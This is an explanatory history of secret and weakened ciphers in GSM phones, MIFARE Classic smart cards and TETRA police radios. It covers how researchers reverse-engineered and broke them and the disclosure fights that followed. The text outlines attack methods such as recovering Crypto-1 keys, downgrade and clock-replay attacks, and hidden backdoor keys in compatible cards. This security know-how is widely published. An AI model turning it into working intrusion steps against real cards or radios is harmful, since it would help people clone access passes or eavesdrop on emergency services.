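In 2002 the phone industry added A5/3, a cipher with a published design. Its core is KASUMI, a simplified version of an earlier published cipher, MISTY. KASUMI also protects third-generation networks.

In *A Practical-Time Attack on the A5/3 Cryptosystem*, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir (2010) recovered KASUMI's full 128-bit key in under two hours on one PC, using 2^26 messages and a gigabyte of memory. Their method is a related-key attack, in which the attacker has messages encrypted under the unknown key and under other keys that differ from it in known ways. They called it a sandwich attack because it splits the cipher into two thick slices with a thin one between them (The Register, 2010).

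The attack did not break phone calls. It needs four related keys, which are easy to arrange in a laboratory. On a phone network, however, the SIM computes each session key from a random challenge and a secret, and an eavesdropper cannot make it produce keys with the right differences. Van den Broek also pointed out that the attacker has to choose the messages. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2010) saw no reason to panic, but noted that KASUMI's designers had written that they had dealt with related keys when they simplified MISTY. The designers were wrong, and the original MISTY resists this attack. Publishing KASUMI did not prevent the mistake, but it let outsiders find it and work out that callers were safe for the time being.

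### Secrecy, short keys and policy

A5/1 became easy to break mainly because its key and state were too short, not because its design was secret. Nohl's tables would work against any stream cipher with a 64-bit state, published or secret, and he wrote that no cleverer attack suited the way GSM uses A5/1. A 128-bit key and a state to match would have made the tables impractical. If the engineers' account is right, British pressure for a short key therefore weakened A5/1 more than the confidentiality agreements did. The ten zero bits mattered less to the public attacks, which targeted all 64 bits. They mainly helped anyone with enough computing power to try every key, which in the 1990s meant governments.

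But secrecy kept customers from finding out about the weakening. Critics could object in print to DES's 56-bit key before the government adopted the cipher, but nobody outside the industry could object that a GSM key had only 54 secret bits until Briceno found the zeros. GEA-1's 40-bit strength stayed hidden for more than 20 years. Its designers could hardly have published the cipher without revealing this weakness, since a short computer program can calculate the rank. A warning might have persuaded people to encrypt their own traffic. Most websites and email services did not use encryption in the early 2000s, so an eavesdropper who broke GEA-1 could have read nearly everything.

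Keeping such a weak cipher secret had some benefit, because it kept out amateurs, though probably not intelligence agencies. Searching 2^40 possibilities was already practical in the 2000s, so hobbyists could have read other people's mobile traffic if GEA-1 had been published in 1998. The first public demonstration of this came only in 2011.

### The slow removal of broken ciphers

Secrecy cannot explain why A5/1 was still used after 1999. The GSM Association recommended A5/3 from 2004, but van den Broek had heard of only one small operator that had switched by the end of 2009. Nohl blamed the cost. Even a cheap fix, filling the predictable parts of control messages with random bits, was not widely used two years after ETSI standardised it in 2008.

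A network that switches to A5/3 is safe only if its customers' phones refuse the old ciphers. An eavesdropper can record an A5/3 call and its challenge, which the network sends unencrypted. Later, a fake base station sends the phone the same challenge and orders it to use a cipher the attacker can break. The SIM computes the same session key as before, so breaking the weaker cipher also reveals the key to the recorded call. *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017) describes a more direct method, in which the attacker interferes with the opening exchange to block A5/3 and force the phone back to A5/1.

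The industry withdrew A5/2 in 2007, eight years after Goldberg and Wagner broke it. ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found it in every phone they tested, including the iPhone XR and Samsung Galaxy S9 of 2018. The phones they listed had chips from five manufacturers. Few if any operators still used GEA-1 by then, but phones that supported it were open to the same replay trick even in sessions under the stronger GEA-3. The team warned the GSM Association and ETSI before publishing. The body that certifies phones added tests for GEA-1 in January 2021, and ETSI decided that future phones should not support GEA-2 either. Ruhr-Universität Bochum said the old flaws no longer posed a serious threat, because most traffic had moved to newer networks and had its own encryption.

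A5/1 is still in use. Between December 2024 and March 2025, Koch and colleagues placed cheap receivers at ten locations in and around Bonn and recorded 565,115 of the commands that set which cipher a phone uses. On average, A5/1 accounted for 53.8 per cent of the commands at one of Germany's three largest operators, 16.1 per cent at another and about 3 per cent at the third. At the operator with the lowest share, the A5/1 traffic stayed fairly level day and night, so it may come from old sensors and other machines. The traffic at the operator with the highest share rose and fell with people's waking hours, but Koch and colleagues could not tell from the recordings whether old phones or the network's own equipment was the cause.

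## The secret cipher in MIFARE smart cards, 1994 to 2024

The MIFARE Classic is a plastic card with a small chip that communicates by radio with readers on ticket gates and office doors. The card dates from 1994 and comes from NXP, formerly the chip division of the Dutch company Philips. Its cipher, Crypto-1, was as secret as the ones in GSM phones. It was also harder for outsiders to recover, because it existed only as circuitry, with no software to take apart.

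*Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) quotes NXP's estimate that about 200 million of the cards were in use, roughly 85 per cent of the contactless smart card market. London's Oyster card was a MIFARE Classic, and so was the OV-chipkaart, which the Netherlands was introducing for public transport nationwide. The cards also opened doors in ministries, banks, prisons and nuclear power stations, according to Meijer and Verdult's *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*.

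### A short key and a very small circuit

The chip is mostly memory, divided into sectors. Each sector has two keys, and a reader needs one of them to use the data there. The card and the reader start by proving to each other that they know the key:

1. The card sends its serial number and a 32-bit random number, the challenge.
2. Both sides load the 48-bit key into a shift register and mix in the serial number and the challenge.
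3. The reader sends a random number of its own and an answer to the card's challenge, both encrypted.
4. The card checks the answer and returns an encrypted answer to show that it knows the key too.

The reader's answer follows from the card's challenge by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the rule can recover 32 bits of keystream.

Crypto-1 has a single shift register of 48 cells, and each new bit is the XOR of 18 of them. At every tick, a fixed filter function combines 20 of the cells into one bit of keystream. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, by Nohl, Evans and colleagues, reports that the whole circuit takes up about as much space as 400 simple logic gates, compared with 3,400 for the smallest AES circuit known at the time. A MIFARE Classic chip cost about €0.50 in small quantities. Chips with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much.

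### Recovering the cipher from the chip

In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hackers' conference in Berlin that they had reconstructed Crypto-1 with a Berlin hacker known as Starbug. David Evans of the University of Virginia co-wrote the full account in 2008. Nohl later led the project to build the A5/1 tables.

The team dissolved cards in acetone, which took about half an hour and left the bare chips, each about one square millimetre. They then polished away the chip's six layers one at a time and photographed each layer through an ordinary microscope at 500 times magnification. The chips kept tilting, so a single photograph often showed parts of several layers, and the team joined the pieces with free software for making panoramas.

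The chip has several thousand logic gates of only about 70 kinds. The team identified one example of each kind by hand, and a program found all the others in under ten minutes. A stream cipher with a 48-bit key had to contain a 48-bit register and a number of XOR gates, and the team found both in one corner of the chip. Next to them was a circuit with an output but no input, which looked like a random-number generator. The team traced the wires in these two parts, mostly by eye, and found nothing in the circuitry meant to confuse them.

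The photographs did not show the order in which the key and the serial number entered the register, so the team changed both slightly and looked for combinations that a reader still accepted.

### Recovering it from radio traffic

A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen, led by Bart Jacobs, recovered the cipher without opening a chip. Garcia and colleagues built a device for about €40 that could imitate any card, and used it with a reader whose keys they could set. They could put the register into any state by choosing the key, the serial number and the challenge.

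The reader produced the same sequence of supposedly random numbers every time it restarted, so the first encrypted bit it sent depended only on the filter. The group changed one cell of the register at a time and restarted the reader. If the encrypted bit changed, the filter used that cell. These tests showed that the filter took its 20 inputs from the odd-numbered cells from 9 to 47. The group guessed that the filter handled them in five sets of four, like the filter in Hitag2, another NXP cipher, whose description was already on the internet. They confirmed the guess and found the exact function by testing all 16 combinations of inputs for each set.

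The two recoveries were not fully independent, since the Radboud group credited the Berlin talk with stimulating its work. But Nohl and Plötz had withheld some details, including the filter, which Radboud had to work out alone. A better disguised circuit would have slowed the microscope team without affecting the Radboud method. The reader's weak random numbers, a flaw in the secret design, made the Radboud method much easier and so helped reveal the rest of the design.

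### What a reviewer would have noticed

Crypto-1's 48-bit key was too short. Critics had objected in the 1970s even to the 56-bit key of DES. The short key mattered less while the cipher was secret, because an attacker had to try each key on a real card. Meijer and Verdult estimated that this took about six milliseconds per guess, or more than 44,000 years to try every key. Once people could run the cipher on their own machines, Nohl and colleagues estimated that 64 programmable chips could try every key in under 50 minutes. The card therefore relied on the secrecy of its design for much of its protection, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle.

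The random numbers that the card sent as challenges were also predictable. A 16-bit shift register generated them, so there were only 65,535 possible challenges, and the sequence repeated every 0.6 seconds. The register returned to the same starting state whenever the card powered up, so an attacker who waited the same length of time before requesting a challenge got the same one each time.

The filter gave away the register's contents because all its inputs came from odd-numbered cells. After one tick every bit has moved along by one cell, so the next bit of keystream depends only on bits that started in even-numbered cells. An attacker can therefore solve for the two halves separately:

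1. List every combination of the 20 odd-numbered cells that produces the first keystream bit. Half of the 2^20 combinations do, which is 524,288.
2. Move on two ticks. One new bit has come into use, and it can be 0 or 1, but on average only half of the extended combinations produce the right keystream bit. The list stays about the same length.
3. Do the same for the even-numbered cells with the keystream bits in between.
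4. Match the two lists, using the rule that generates the register's new bits.

This gives the state of the register. The attacker then runs the cipher backwards to the starting state, which is the key itself.

Another mistake resembled one in GSM's use of error-correcting codes. After each byte, the card sends a parity bit, which records whether the byte has an odd or even number of ones. The card calculates this bit from the unencrypted byte, then encrypts it with the same keystream bit as the first bit of the next byte. An eavesdropper can therefore tell whether the two bits were equal before encryption.

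Outside reviewers would very likely have caught most of these flaws in 1994. Recognizing the problems with the key length and the random numbers takes no special knowledge, and Meijer and Verdult cite published advice from 1988 and 1991 against ciphers whose output uses only part of their internal state. Reviewers might have missed the algebraic attacks, which researchers developed for stream ciphers only in the early 2000s.

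NXP could also have acted on such a review without making the chip larger. Nohl and colleagues pointed out that the cipher's own register could have supplied better random numbers. Removing the separate generator would then have left room for a 64-bit cipher. They did not think this would make the card suitable for high-security uses, but it would have ruled out a cheap search of all the keys.

### The cost of finding a key

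An algebraic attack expresses the cipher as equations whose unknowns are the key bits, then runs a general-purpose solver on them. In April 2008, Courtois, Nohl and O'Neil reported in *Algebraic Attacks on the Crypto-1 Stream Cipher in MiFare Classic* that a PC could find the key this way in 200 seconds from a single encryption. They described the cipher's security as "close to zero".

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Preparation | Time to find a key |
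|---|---|---|---|
| Nohl and colleagues, trying every key | two recorded exchanges | none | under 50 minutes on 64 programmable chips |
| Nohl and colleagues, stored tables | two messages from a reader | a few terabytes of tables | minutes |
| Courtois and colleagues | one encryption | none | 200 seconds on a PC |
| Garcia and colleagues, stored table | 4,096 failed logins at a reader, taking 2 to 14 minutes | one afternoon, 1 terabyte | one table search |
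| Garcia and colleagues, split register | one or two failed logins at a reader | none | under a second on a PC |
| Meijer and Verdult, hardened cards | 6 to 12 minutes near a card, and one of its keys | none | 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop |

The key and the serial number enter the register by simple XOR, so for any serial number, some key leads to the same register state. Nohl's tables, computed for one card, therefore also give the keys of all the others. This made even bus tickets worth attacking, because an attacker could compute the tables once and use them on many cards.

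The Radboud group successfully tested its attacks on the Oyster card and the OV-chipkaart. It also cloned a pass to its own university building. An attacker could clone an employee's pass by bumping into the employee with a portable reader.

### NXP's request for an injunction

The Radboud group had a working attack on Friday 7 March 2008. According to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008), the university told the Dutch government that day because national security might be at stake. Experts from the intelligence service came to Nijmegen on Saturday and confirmed that the attack worked. The university told NXP on Sunday and the company behind the OV-chipkaart on Monday. On Wednesday the interior minister informed parliament, and the university announced the flaw without giving the details. It advised owners of sensitive buildings to strengthen their other checks.

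At that stage the attacker still had to record several hours of failed logins. By the time the full paper was ready, the attack took less than a second. The group sent the paper to NXP in confidence in June, planning to present it at a conference in Málaga in October. According to Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, the university offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but NXP refused. The company applied for an injunction instead, and the court in Arnhem heard the case on 10 July.

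The court refused the injunction on 18 July 2008. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* summarises its reasons:

- A ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows restrictions only for a pressing social need that has been convincingly shown.
- The university had acted with due care.
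- Informing the public about the chip's serious flaws would help people to protect themselves.
- Any damage to NXP would come from its having produced a deficient chip, for which NXP itself was responsible.

DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) reported that NXP's director, Fred Rausch, said it was a shame that the paper would come out before the company had time to take extra measures, and that it had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning. He had a point about the time, because NXP expected some customers to need months to change their systems and others years, and they had about seven months between the private warning and the conference. The court's remark about who was responsible for the damage does not resolve this problem, because NXP's customers were the most exposed to cloning.

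But a ban would have achieved little. The university's March announcement and the algebraic attack in April had already made the card's weakness public, and several groups had the cipher. Stopping one of them from publishing would mainly have kept customers from learning how easy the attack had become.

### The Megamos car-key case

Two members of the Radboud team, Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult, were less successful in an English court five years later. With Barış Ege, they had analysed Megamos Crypto, a secret cipher in the chips that stop a car from starting without its own key, and they planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen, which used the chips, applied to the High Court in London, and in June 2013 the court granted an interim injunction against publication. The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

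Both courts weighed free speech against security, but the facts differed. The Radboud group had worked out Crypto-1 from its own experiments and other researchers' published results. The Megamos team had taken its cipher from a car-key programming tool sold on the internet, and the English judge thought the tool's makers had probably obtained the cipher improperly. He also gave great weight to the risk of theft for millions of cars, whereas much of the risk from MIFARE was lost bus fares.

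A weakness of the English injunction was that car thieves could buy the same tool, which had been on sale since 2009. The injunction kept the analysis of the cipher from thieves, but also from car owners and from engineers choosing chips for new models.

### The hardened cards and the attack of 2015

Most of the 2008 attacks required a reader, and the readers at ticket gates and office entrances are often in view of cameras. From 2009, researchers could find the keys using only the card, so an attacker could work in private. These attacks relied on the card's predictable random numbers or on an encrypted error message it sent after a failed login. Manufacturers could fix both weaknesses without changing the readers, and they began selling "hardened" cards with these fixes.

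In 2015 Meijer and Verdult used the parity bits to break the hardened cards too. Their attack starts with one known key, which is usually easy to get because most systems leave a factory key on an unused sector. After logging in with it, the attacker requests access to another sector, and the card sends a new challenge encrypted under that sector's key. XORing the eight bits of an encrypted byte with its encrypted parity bit cancels the message and leaves the XOR of nine keystream bits.

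The attacker collects this result for all 256 possible values of the first encrypted byte and counts how many are 1. The total depends only on the contents of the register, so the attacker can rule out every key that would give a different total. Combined with similar tests, this cuts the search from 2^48 keys to about 2^30, roughly 260,000 times fewer.

No compatible card could avoid the problem, because card readers require the parity bits in this form. Meijer and Verdult gave NXP seven months' notice, about as much as Radboud had given in 2008. This time NXP met them to discuss the attack and asked them to comment on a draft letter to its customers. In the letter, NXP acknowledged their work and discouraged further use of the technology.

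### What thirteen years of secrecy were worth

The best argument for NXP's approach is that it worked for a long time. The card gave transport operators a cheap, fast ticket, and no outsider announced a break of it between 1994 and the end of 2007. A cipher that lasts a decade may be good enough for transport tickets, because someone who clones a bus pass gains little and operators can look for suspicious journeys in their central records.

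However, the card was cheap because its circuit was small, and NXP could have published that circuit. A competitor may also have known the secret protocol about halfway through its thirteen years of secrecy, while customers still could not judge what they were buying. In *MIFARE Classic*, Teuwen reports finding a 2001 patent application from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a Chinese maker of unlicensed compatible chips, that appears to describe the protocol.

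The delay also made the problem more expensive to fix, because the number of cards and readers kept growing. At the small-quantity prices of 2008, 200 million better chips would have cost at least €200 million. Choosing them from the start would have cost at least €100 million more than buying the MIFARE Classic. These figures are rough. Large buyers pay less and operators replace worn-out cards anyway, but the figures also leave out new readers, software and labour.

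The buyers bore those costs. A transport operator might have accepted a ticket that would need replacing after ten or fifteen years, if anyone had told it. The card was a worse choice for prisons and banks, because one cloned pass can do serious harm and a door lock often has no central record that would reveal the clone. An early public review would have let these customers choose a different card before they installed the readers.

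### Hidden keys in compatible cards

Many organizations never replaced their systems. Teuwen, of the security company Quarkslab, wrote in 2024 that the card was still very popular because changing systems remained costly. Much of the supply now comes from other manufacturers. In 2020 Fudan released a version, the FM11RF08S, that resisted every attack then known that required only the card and not a reader.

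Teuwen tested this card with undocumented commands. It accepted several for logging in, but they required a key other than the sector's own two. He guessed that every sector might use the same extra key, and a program he had written to find shared keys recovered it within two minutes. That key opened every FM11RF08S he could test. Someone who knows it can read the card's data and then work out all the owner's keys, which took 17 minutes on a card with 32 different ones. Teuwen had found Fudan's cards in hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and he thought many buyers did not know they had them.

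Fudan's older cards had a different hidden key, which, to Teuwen's surprise, also worked on cards that NXP had made between about 1998 and 2001 and on some from the German company Infineon. NXP's later cards still accepted the extra commands, but only with the owner's keys. One plausible explanation is that the original chip had a factory-testing feature that Fudan copied and NXP later disabled, but Teuwen left the question open. Fudan's newer card has a new key, which suggests that somebody there knew about the feature and decided to keep it.

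Sixteen years of public attacks on Crypto-1 had not revealed the hidden commands. Nohl's team had reconstructed the cipher and the random-number generator but not the control logic, and most later researchers focused on the cipher and the documented protocol. Teuwen advised owners to check their installations and said that many alternative cards were more robust, but he would not guarantee that those cards had no hidden keys.

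## The secret ciphers of TETRA police radios, 1995 to 2025

Most of the world's police forces carry radios that follow TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio), a standard that the European standards body ETSI issued in 1995. Anyone could read most of the standard, but the ciphers stayed secret until Carlo Meijer and two colleagues published three of them in 2023. Meijer had also helped to break the hardened MIFARE cards in 2015.

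### A public standard with secret ciphers

*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) lists the Dutch, Belgian, German and Swedish emergency services among TETRA's users, along with armies, prisons, ports and airports. TETRA also carries data between machines, which lets operators of pipelines, railways and electricity networks monitor and control remote equipment. According to ETSI (2023), more than 120 countries had TETRA networks.

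Like GSM, TETRA encrypts the radio link between the handset and the base station. It has four ciphers for this, all of them stream ciphers that nominally have an 80-bit key:

- TEA1, for general use worldwide
- TEA2, for emergency services in Europe
- TEA3, for emergency services elsewhere
- TEA4, also for general use, which hardly anyone adopted

Some users add an optional second layer, end-to-end encryption, which protects a message all the way from one radio to another. This layer is expensive. The standard gives only guidelines for it, so manufacturers sell their own versions, which often do not work together.

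According to Crypto Museum's *TEA2*, Philips Crypto, a company in Eindhoven, designed the TEA2 cipher in 1996 and 1997 for SAGE, ETSI's group of cipher experts. The other members of SAGE evaluated it. SAGE was a closed community of the kind Ellis defended.

ETSI gave the designs only to manufacturers it considered "bona fide", which had to sign a confidentiality agreement and protect their products against reverse engineering. For TEA2, even companies that repaired or destroyed the radios needed a licence. But many manufacturers, in many countries, sold millions of radios that contained the ciphers.

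### Getting the ciphers out of a radio

Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels run Midnight Blue, a Dutch security consultancy. They began work on TETRA in January 2021 with a grant from a non-profit foundation, which was using European Commission money. They chose a common Motorola radio and found its software updates on amateur radio forums.

The updates contained the ciphers, but Motorola had encrypted them with AES, and the radio decrypted them only inside a protected area of its chip. The team exploited a programming error to run its own code on the radio, then timed the chip as it decrypted. Decryption took slightly longer whenever the chip had to fetch part of a lookup table from slower memory. This flaw in how the chip ran AES, rather than in AES itself, let the team work out the key from the pattern of delays.

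This gave the team TEA1, TEA2, TEA3 and the algorithms that TETRA uses to check identities and distribute keys. Motorola offered no radio with TEA4, so that cipher stayed secret. The team worked for a small company and needed less than a year to recover the others, which ETSI had kept secret for about 25 years. By December 2021 the team had enough to warn the Dutch government's cyber security centre.

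### TEA1's missing 48 bits

TEA1 takes an 80-bit key and feeds its ten bytes, one at a time, into a register that holds only four. The keystream then depends only on the register's 32 bits and the network's clock, which is public, so an eavesdropper has to search only 2^32 possibilities, or 4.3 billion. A consumer graphics card from 2016 did this in 52 seconds. At that speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

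The eavesdropper only has to listen, and can also decrypt old recordings or encrypt forged messages. Midnight Blue told users to treat TEA1 as equivalent to no encryption. It warned that an attacker could open circuit breakers in a substation or tamper with railway signalling messages. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, replied that forging messages is much harder than reading them because forgery requires a false base station.

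No software update can repair TEA1, because a radio with a corrected cipher could not communicate with radios still using TEA1. An operator has to move every radio on the network to another cipher at once.

The designers shortened the key on purpose. Cees Jansen, who helped to develop the ciphers at Philips Crypto, told Crypto Museum that ETSI had required it (*TETRA:BURST*, 2023). He objected to the word "backdoor" because every company that had the specification could see that the key was shortened. That was true of manufacturers, but their customers saw only an 80-bit key. TEA1 had a backdoor in the usual sense of the word, a deliberate weakness that anyone who knew about it could exploit.

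### A clock that anyone can set

A second serious flaw was in the way TETRA uses the ciphers, so it affected all of them. To avoid using the same keystream twice, TETRA generates it from both the key and the time. The network's clock repeats only after about 23 days, and operators are supposed to change the key before then.

Radios set their clocks from a broadcast that is neither encrypted nor authenticated. An attacker with a false base station can therefore set a radio's clock back to the time of a message they recorded earlier. The radio then generates the same keystream again, and the attacker can work it out from the radio's responses and use it to decrypt the recording.

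According to *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, the conference slides of Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer (2023), ETSI called the attack theoretical and turned down a request for a base station to test it on. The team bought an old one and showed that the attack worked. They did not demonstrate the remaining step, drowning out a real network's signal, but expected it to be fairly easy where reception is poor.

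This flaw was in the public part of the standard, so anyone could have found it without seeing a secret cipher, yet no one published it for more than two decades. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy discouraged researchers from looking at TETRA at all, and they note that the equipment needed to test an attack was hard to get. Their explanation is plausible but hard to prove. Publishing the specification did not by itself lead people to check it.

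The team needed the secret algorithms to find two of the other flaws. TETRA disguises the identity of each radio, but undoing the disguise takes only about 2^40 steps, which took the graphics card 16 seconds. Criminals could use this to detect a surveillance team or get early warning of a raid. The team withheld the details until December 2023 at the request of some affected organisations.

The second of these flaws concerned the session key, which TETRA forms by XORing two values. A false base station that can predict the radio's next random number can make the two values equal, which makes the key all zeros. The public documents did not state that the number had to be unpredictable. Motorola had the secret design, but its radio derived the number only from an internal clock.

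### Who knew about the short key

Every manufacturer that built TEA1 into a radio must have known that it cut the key to 32 bits, since its engineers had to program that step. Some governments knew as well. According to Crypto Museum, Gert Roelofsen, who sat on ETSI's expert group for the Dutch telecom company KPN, told the newspaper De Volkskrant that the government had known about it for 30 years.

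In 2006, two executives of the Italian defence group Finmeccanica went to the US embassy in Rome to discuss a planned sale of TETRA equipment to Iran. The embassy's confidential cable about the meeting later leaked, and the text is on the Italian site Zeus News. One executive insisted that international export controls did not cover TETRA, and said that its encryption was "less than 40-bits", below the level considered for military use. He did not name the cipher, but TEA1 is the only one of the four with a key that short. Wolf (2012), in *U.S. tried to stop in 2006 that the Italian Selex sold TETRA*, reported that the company went on to sell radios worth €6.5 million for the police of Isfahan and Mashhad. It is not clear whether the Iranian police were ever told that the encryption was under 40 bits.

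After Midnight Blue had extracted the ciphers, it learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. They had found the same weakness and did not intend to publish it.

Many buyers apparently did not know how weak TEA1 was. Wetzels and colleagues found tenders from the previous five years in which Poland, Bulgaria, Croatia, Moldova and Montenegro had bought TEA1 equipment for their police or armed forces. ETSI's rules would have allowed all five to use TEA2. A police force that understood the difference would probably not have chosen a 32-bit cipher over an 80-bit one.

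### ETSI's defence

In July 2023, Murgatroyd told the journalist Kim Zetter that ETSI would have preferred the strongest possible key, but that export rules prevented this: "if it had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable" (*Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*). ETSI also said in its official statement that export regulations determined the strength of the encryption, and that this did not make it a backdoor.

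Export rules could plausibly explain why TEA1 was weak. ETSI's experts weakened GEA-1, the mobile internet cipher, at about the same time and under similar pressure. But GEA-1 kept 40 bits of security, which makes it 256 times harder to search than TEA1, so the rules do not obviously explain why TEA1 had to be reduced to 32 bits.

They also do not explain the 80-bit label. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, the first outside study of TEA3, by Alich, Askeland and colleagues, points out that a cipher with an openly declared 32-bit key would also have complied. When Zetter asked why ETSI had not told people the real figure, Murgatroyd answered that the algorithms were private. He thought customers were responsible for making sure their systems were secure enough, though he agreed that this is difficult with a private algorithm. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the vendors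 knew and could have advised their customers.

Murgatroyd also assumed that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue tested this on a 1998 Toshiba laptop and found a key in 12.5 hours, so a hundred such laptops would have needed about eight minutes.

ETSI next argued that it knew of no attacks on working networks. This is weak evidence, because someone who records TEA1 traffic and decrypts it at home leaves nothing to detect. Zetter remarked that an intelligence agency would not tell ETSI about its successes, and Murgatroyd conceded the point. Wetzels and colleagues cite documents leaked by Edward Snowden which show that the NSA and its Australian counterpart planned to collect the Indonesian police's TETRA traffic during the 2007 climate conference in Bali. Other leaked files mention GCHQ collecting TETRA traffic in an operation against Argentina in 2009. The documents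 show that agencies were trying to listen to TETRA, but not that they used these particular flaws.

When Zetter said that TETRA owed its reputation to obscurity, Murgatroyd replied that obscurity is "also a way of maintaining security". He was partly right, because breaking into the Motorola radio took skill, and the secrecy probably kept hobbyists and ordinary criminals away from TEA1 for a quarter of a century. But operators of pipelines and power grids also have good reason to worry about governments, and secrecy would have done much less against a government that could ask a local manufacturer for the specification or steal a copy.

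Murgatroyd also argued that, apart from the flaw in TEA1, all the flaws were in the open protocol rather than the secret algorithms. That is true of the flaw involving the clock, but not of those involving the disguised identities or the all-zero key. He said ETSI was grateful to learn of three vulnerabilities it had not known about.

It is still unclear who wanted the short key and why. Schneier, in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, thought it looked as if intelligence agencies had weakened the cipher to make eavesdropping easy. Murgatroyd said that government authorities had given "some assistance" with the designs, and that his committee's predecessor learned of the reduced key only when SAGE delivered the finished algorithm. Export control and eavesdropping overlap as motives, since governments restricted the export of strong ciphers largely so they could keep reading foreign messages.

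### From secrecy to publication

ETSI had already designed three replacements, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, before the flaws became public. In July 2023 Murgatroyd told Zetter that these would also stay secret because governments had strongly recommended it. He accepted that ETSI could publish them, but said he did not know why it chose not to.

The policy lasted about three more months. Zetter reported in *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* that ETSI was reconsidering. In October, at a meeting attended by manufacturers, operators and governments, the committee agreed unanimously to publish all the radio-link ciphers, old and new. ETSI (2023) explained in its November announcement that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, and that public scrutiny allows people to find and fix flaws "before widespread deployment occurs". Midnight Blue had made much the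 same argument in the summer and had already published three of the four old ciphers, so ETSI had less left to keep secret.

ETSI published the specification of the new ciphers, *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specification*, in July 2024. All three are built on Rijndael, the published cipher behind AES, and take a 192-bit key, which first goes through an additional step designed by ETSI. In TEA7, the successor to TEA1 and TEA4, ETSI designed this step to cut the effective key to 56 bits. Publication also revealed that TEA4 has an effective key of 56 bits. ETSI still supplies weakened ciphers, but buyers can now find out which ones they are.

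### TEA3 under outside study

TEA3 looked suspicious from the start because of its lookup table, which should turn each of the 256 possible bytes into a different one. Instead, two inputs give the same output, and one value never occurs as an output. The duplicate and the missing value differ by a single bit, so Meijer and colleagues at first thought it might be a mistake. A cryptographer told Zetter that the table "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected a published attack within a year. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers about the table, and they assured him that it did not weaken the cipher, but Zetter replied that they would be expected to say so.

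In a study completed in late 2024, Alich and eight other academics found no sign that the odd table makes TEA3 easier to break, which supports the British assurance. The table also now seems less likely to be a mistake, because TEA3's successor, TEA6, has a table with a similar fault that reduces TEA6's security by about nine bits.

They did find another oddity in TEA3. The 80-bit register that holds its key behaves like two 40-bit registers joined together, so its output repeats after roughly 2^40 steps instead of a possible 2^80. This would allow an attack slightly faster than the general-purpose ones on about three-quarters of all keys if the time value that TETRA feeds into the cipher were at least 32 bits long, but it is only 29. The designers may have known this limit exactly, as with Skipjack's one-round margin. However, the other three old ciphers also use 29 bits because TETRA's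 clock needs that many, so TEA3's safety from this attack may equally have been luck.

The group's most realistic attack depends on the key being only 80 bits long and on operators rarely changing it. An attacker would spend about €80 million precomputing tables and could then recover a key in about three days. The attack also works against TEA2, and the group rated it somewhere between academic and practical. They recommended replacing every TETRA cipher with AES. They also found a mistake in the specification that ETSI had just published, and had to rely on Midnight Blue's reverse-engineered code to describe TEA3 correctly. The journal version appeared in March 2025 under the more modest title *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3*.

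| Cipher | Intended users | Nominal key | Effective key | Result of outside study so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | general use | 80 bits | 32 bits | broken in under a minute |
| TEA2 | European emergency services | 80 bits | 80 bits | no serious weakness found, but no in-depth study |
| TEA3 | other emergency services | 80 bits | 80 bits | strange design, no practical attack |
| TEA4 | general use | 80 bits | 56 bits | deliberately weak |
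| TEA5 | successor to TEA2 | 192 bits | no reduction reported | no in-depth study |
| TEA6 | successor to TEA3 | 192 bits | about 183 bits | no in-depth study |
| TEA7 | successor to TEA1 and TEA4 | 192 bits | 56 bits | deliberately weak |

TEA2 and TEA3 have therefore held up so far, and TEA3 has been examined more thoroughly. ETSI made a stronger claim in July 2023, that "extensive analysis" had found no weaknesses in either. Wetzels and colleagues wrote on their slides that they were not cryptographers and that both ciphers needed public scrutiny.

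### The flaws of 2025

In 2023 both ETSI and Midnight Blue advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, though Midnight Blue warned that it could not vouch for products it had been unable to examine. It then examined one and presented the results in August 2025. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that one of the available options, algorithm 135, is a weakened form of AES that cuts the 128-bit key to 56 bits, the length of a DES key. Users who followed the advice and received this option were better protected than with TEA1 alone, but far less well than with full 128-bit AES.

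The end-to-end layer also let an attacker replay recorded calls or insert new voice messages without knowing the key, according to The Stack. An officer might then hear a false order over a channel that was supposed to be secure.

Another flaw affects networks that use TEA1 alongside a stronger cipher. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) explains that these networks use the same key for both ciphers, so an attacker can recover it through TEA1 and then read TEA2 or TEA3 traffic. GSM phones had the same problem with A5/2.

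Midnight Blue also re-examined the update meant to stop attackers from turning back a radio's clock. ETSI had revised the standard in October 2022, and in July 2023 Murgatroyd said the problem was fully mitigated for new products. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the fix was ineffective.

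## Public design competitions and what they catch, 1997 to 2026

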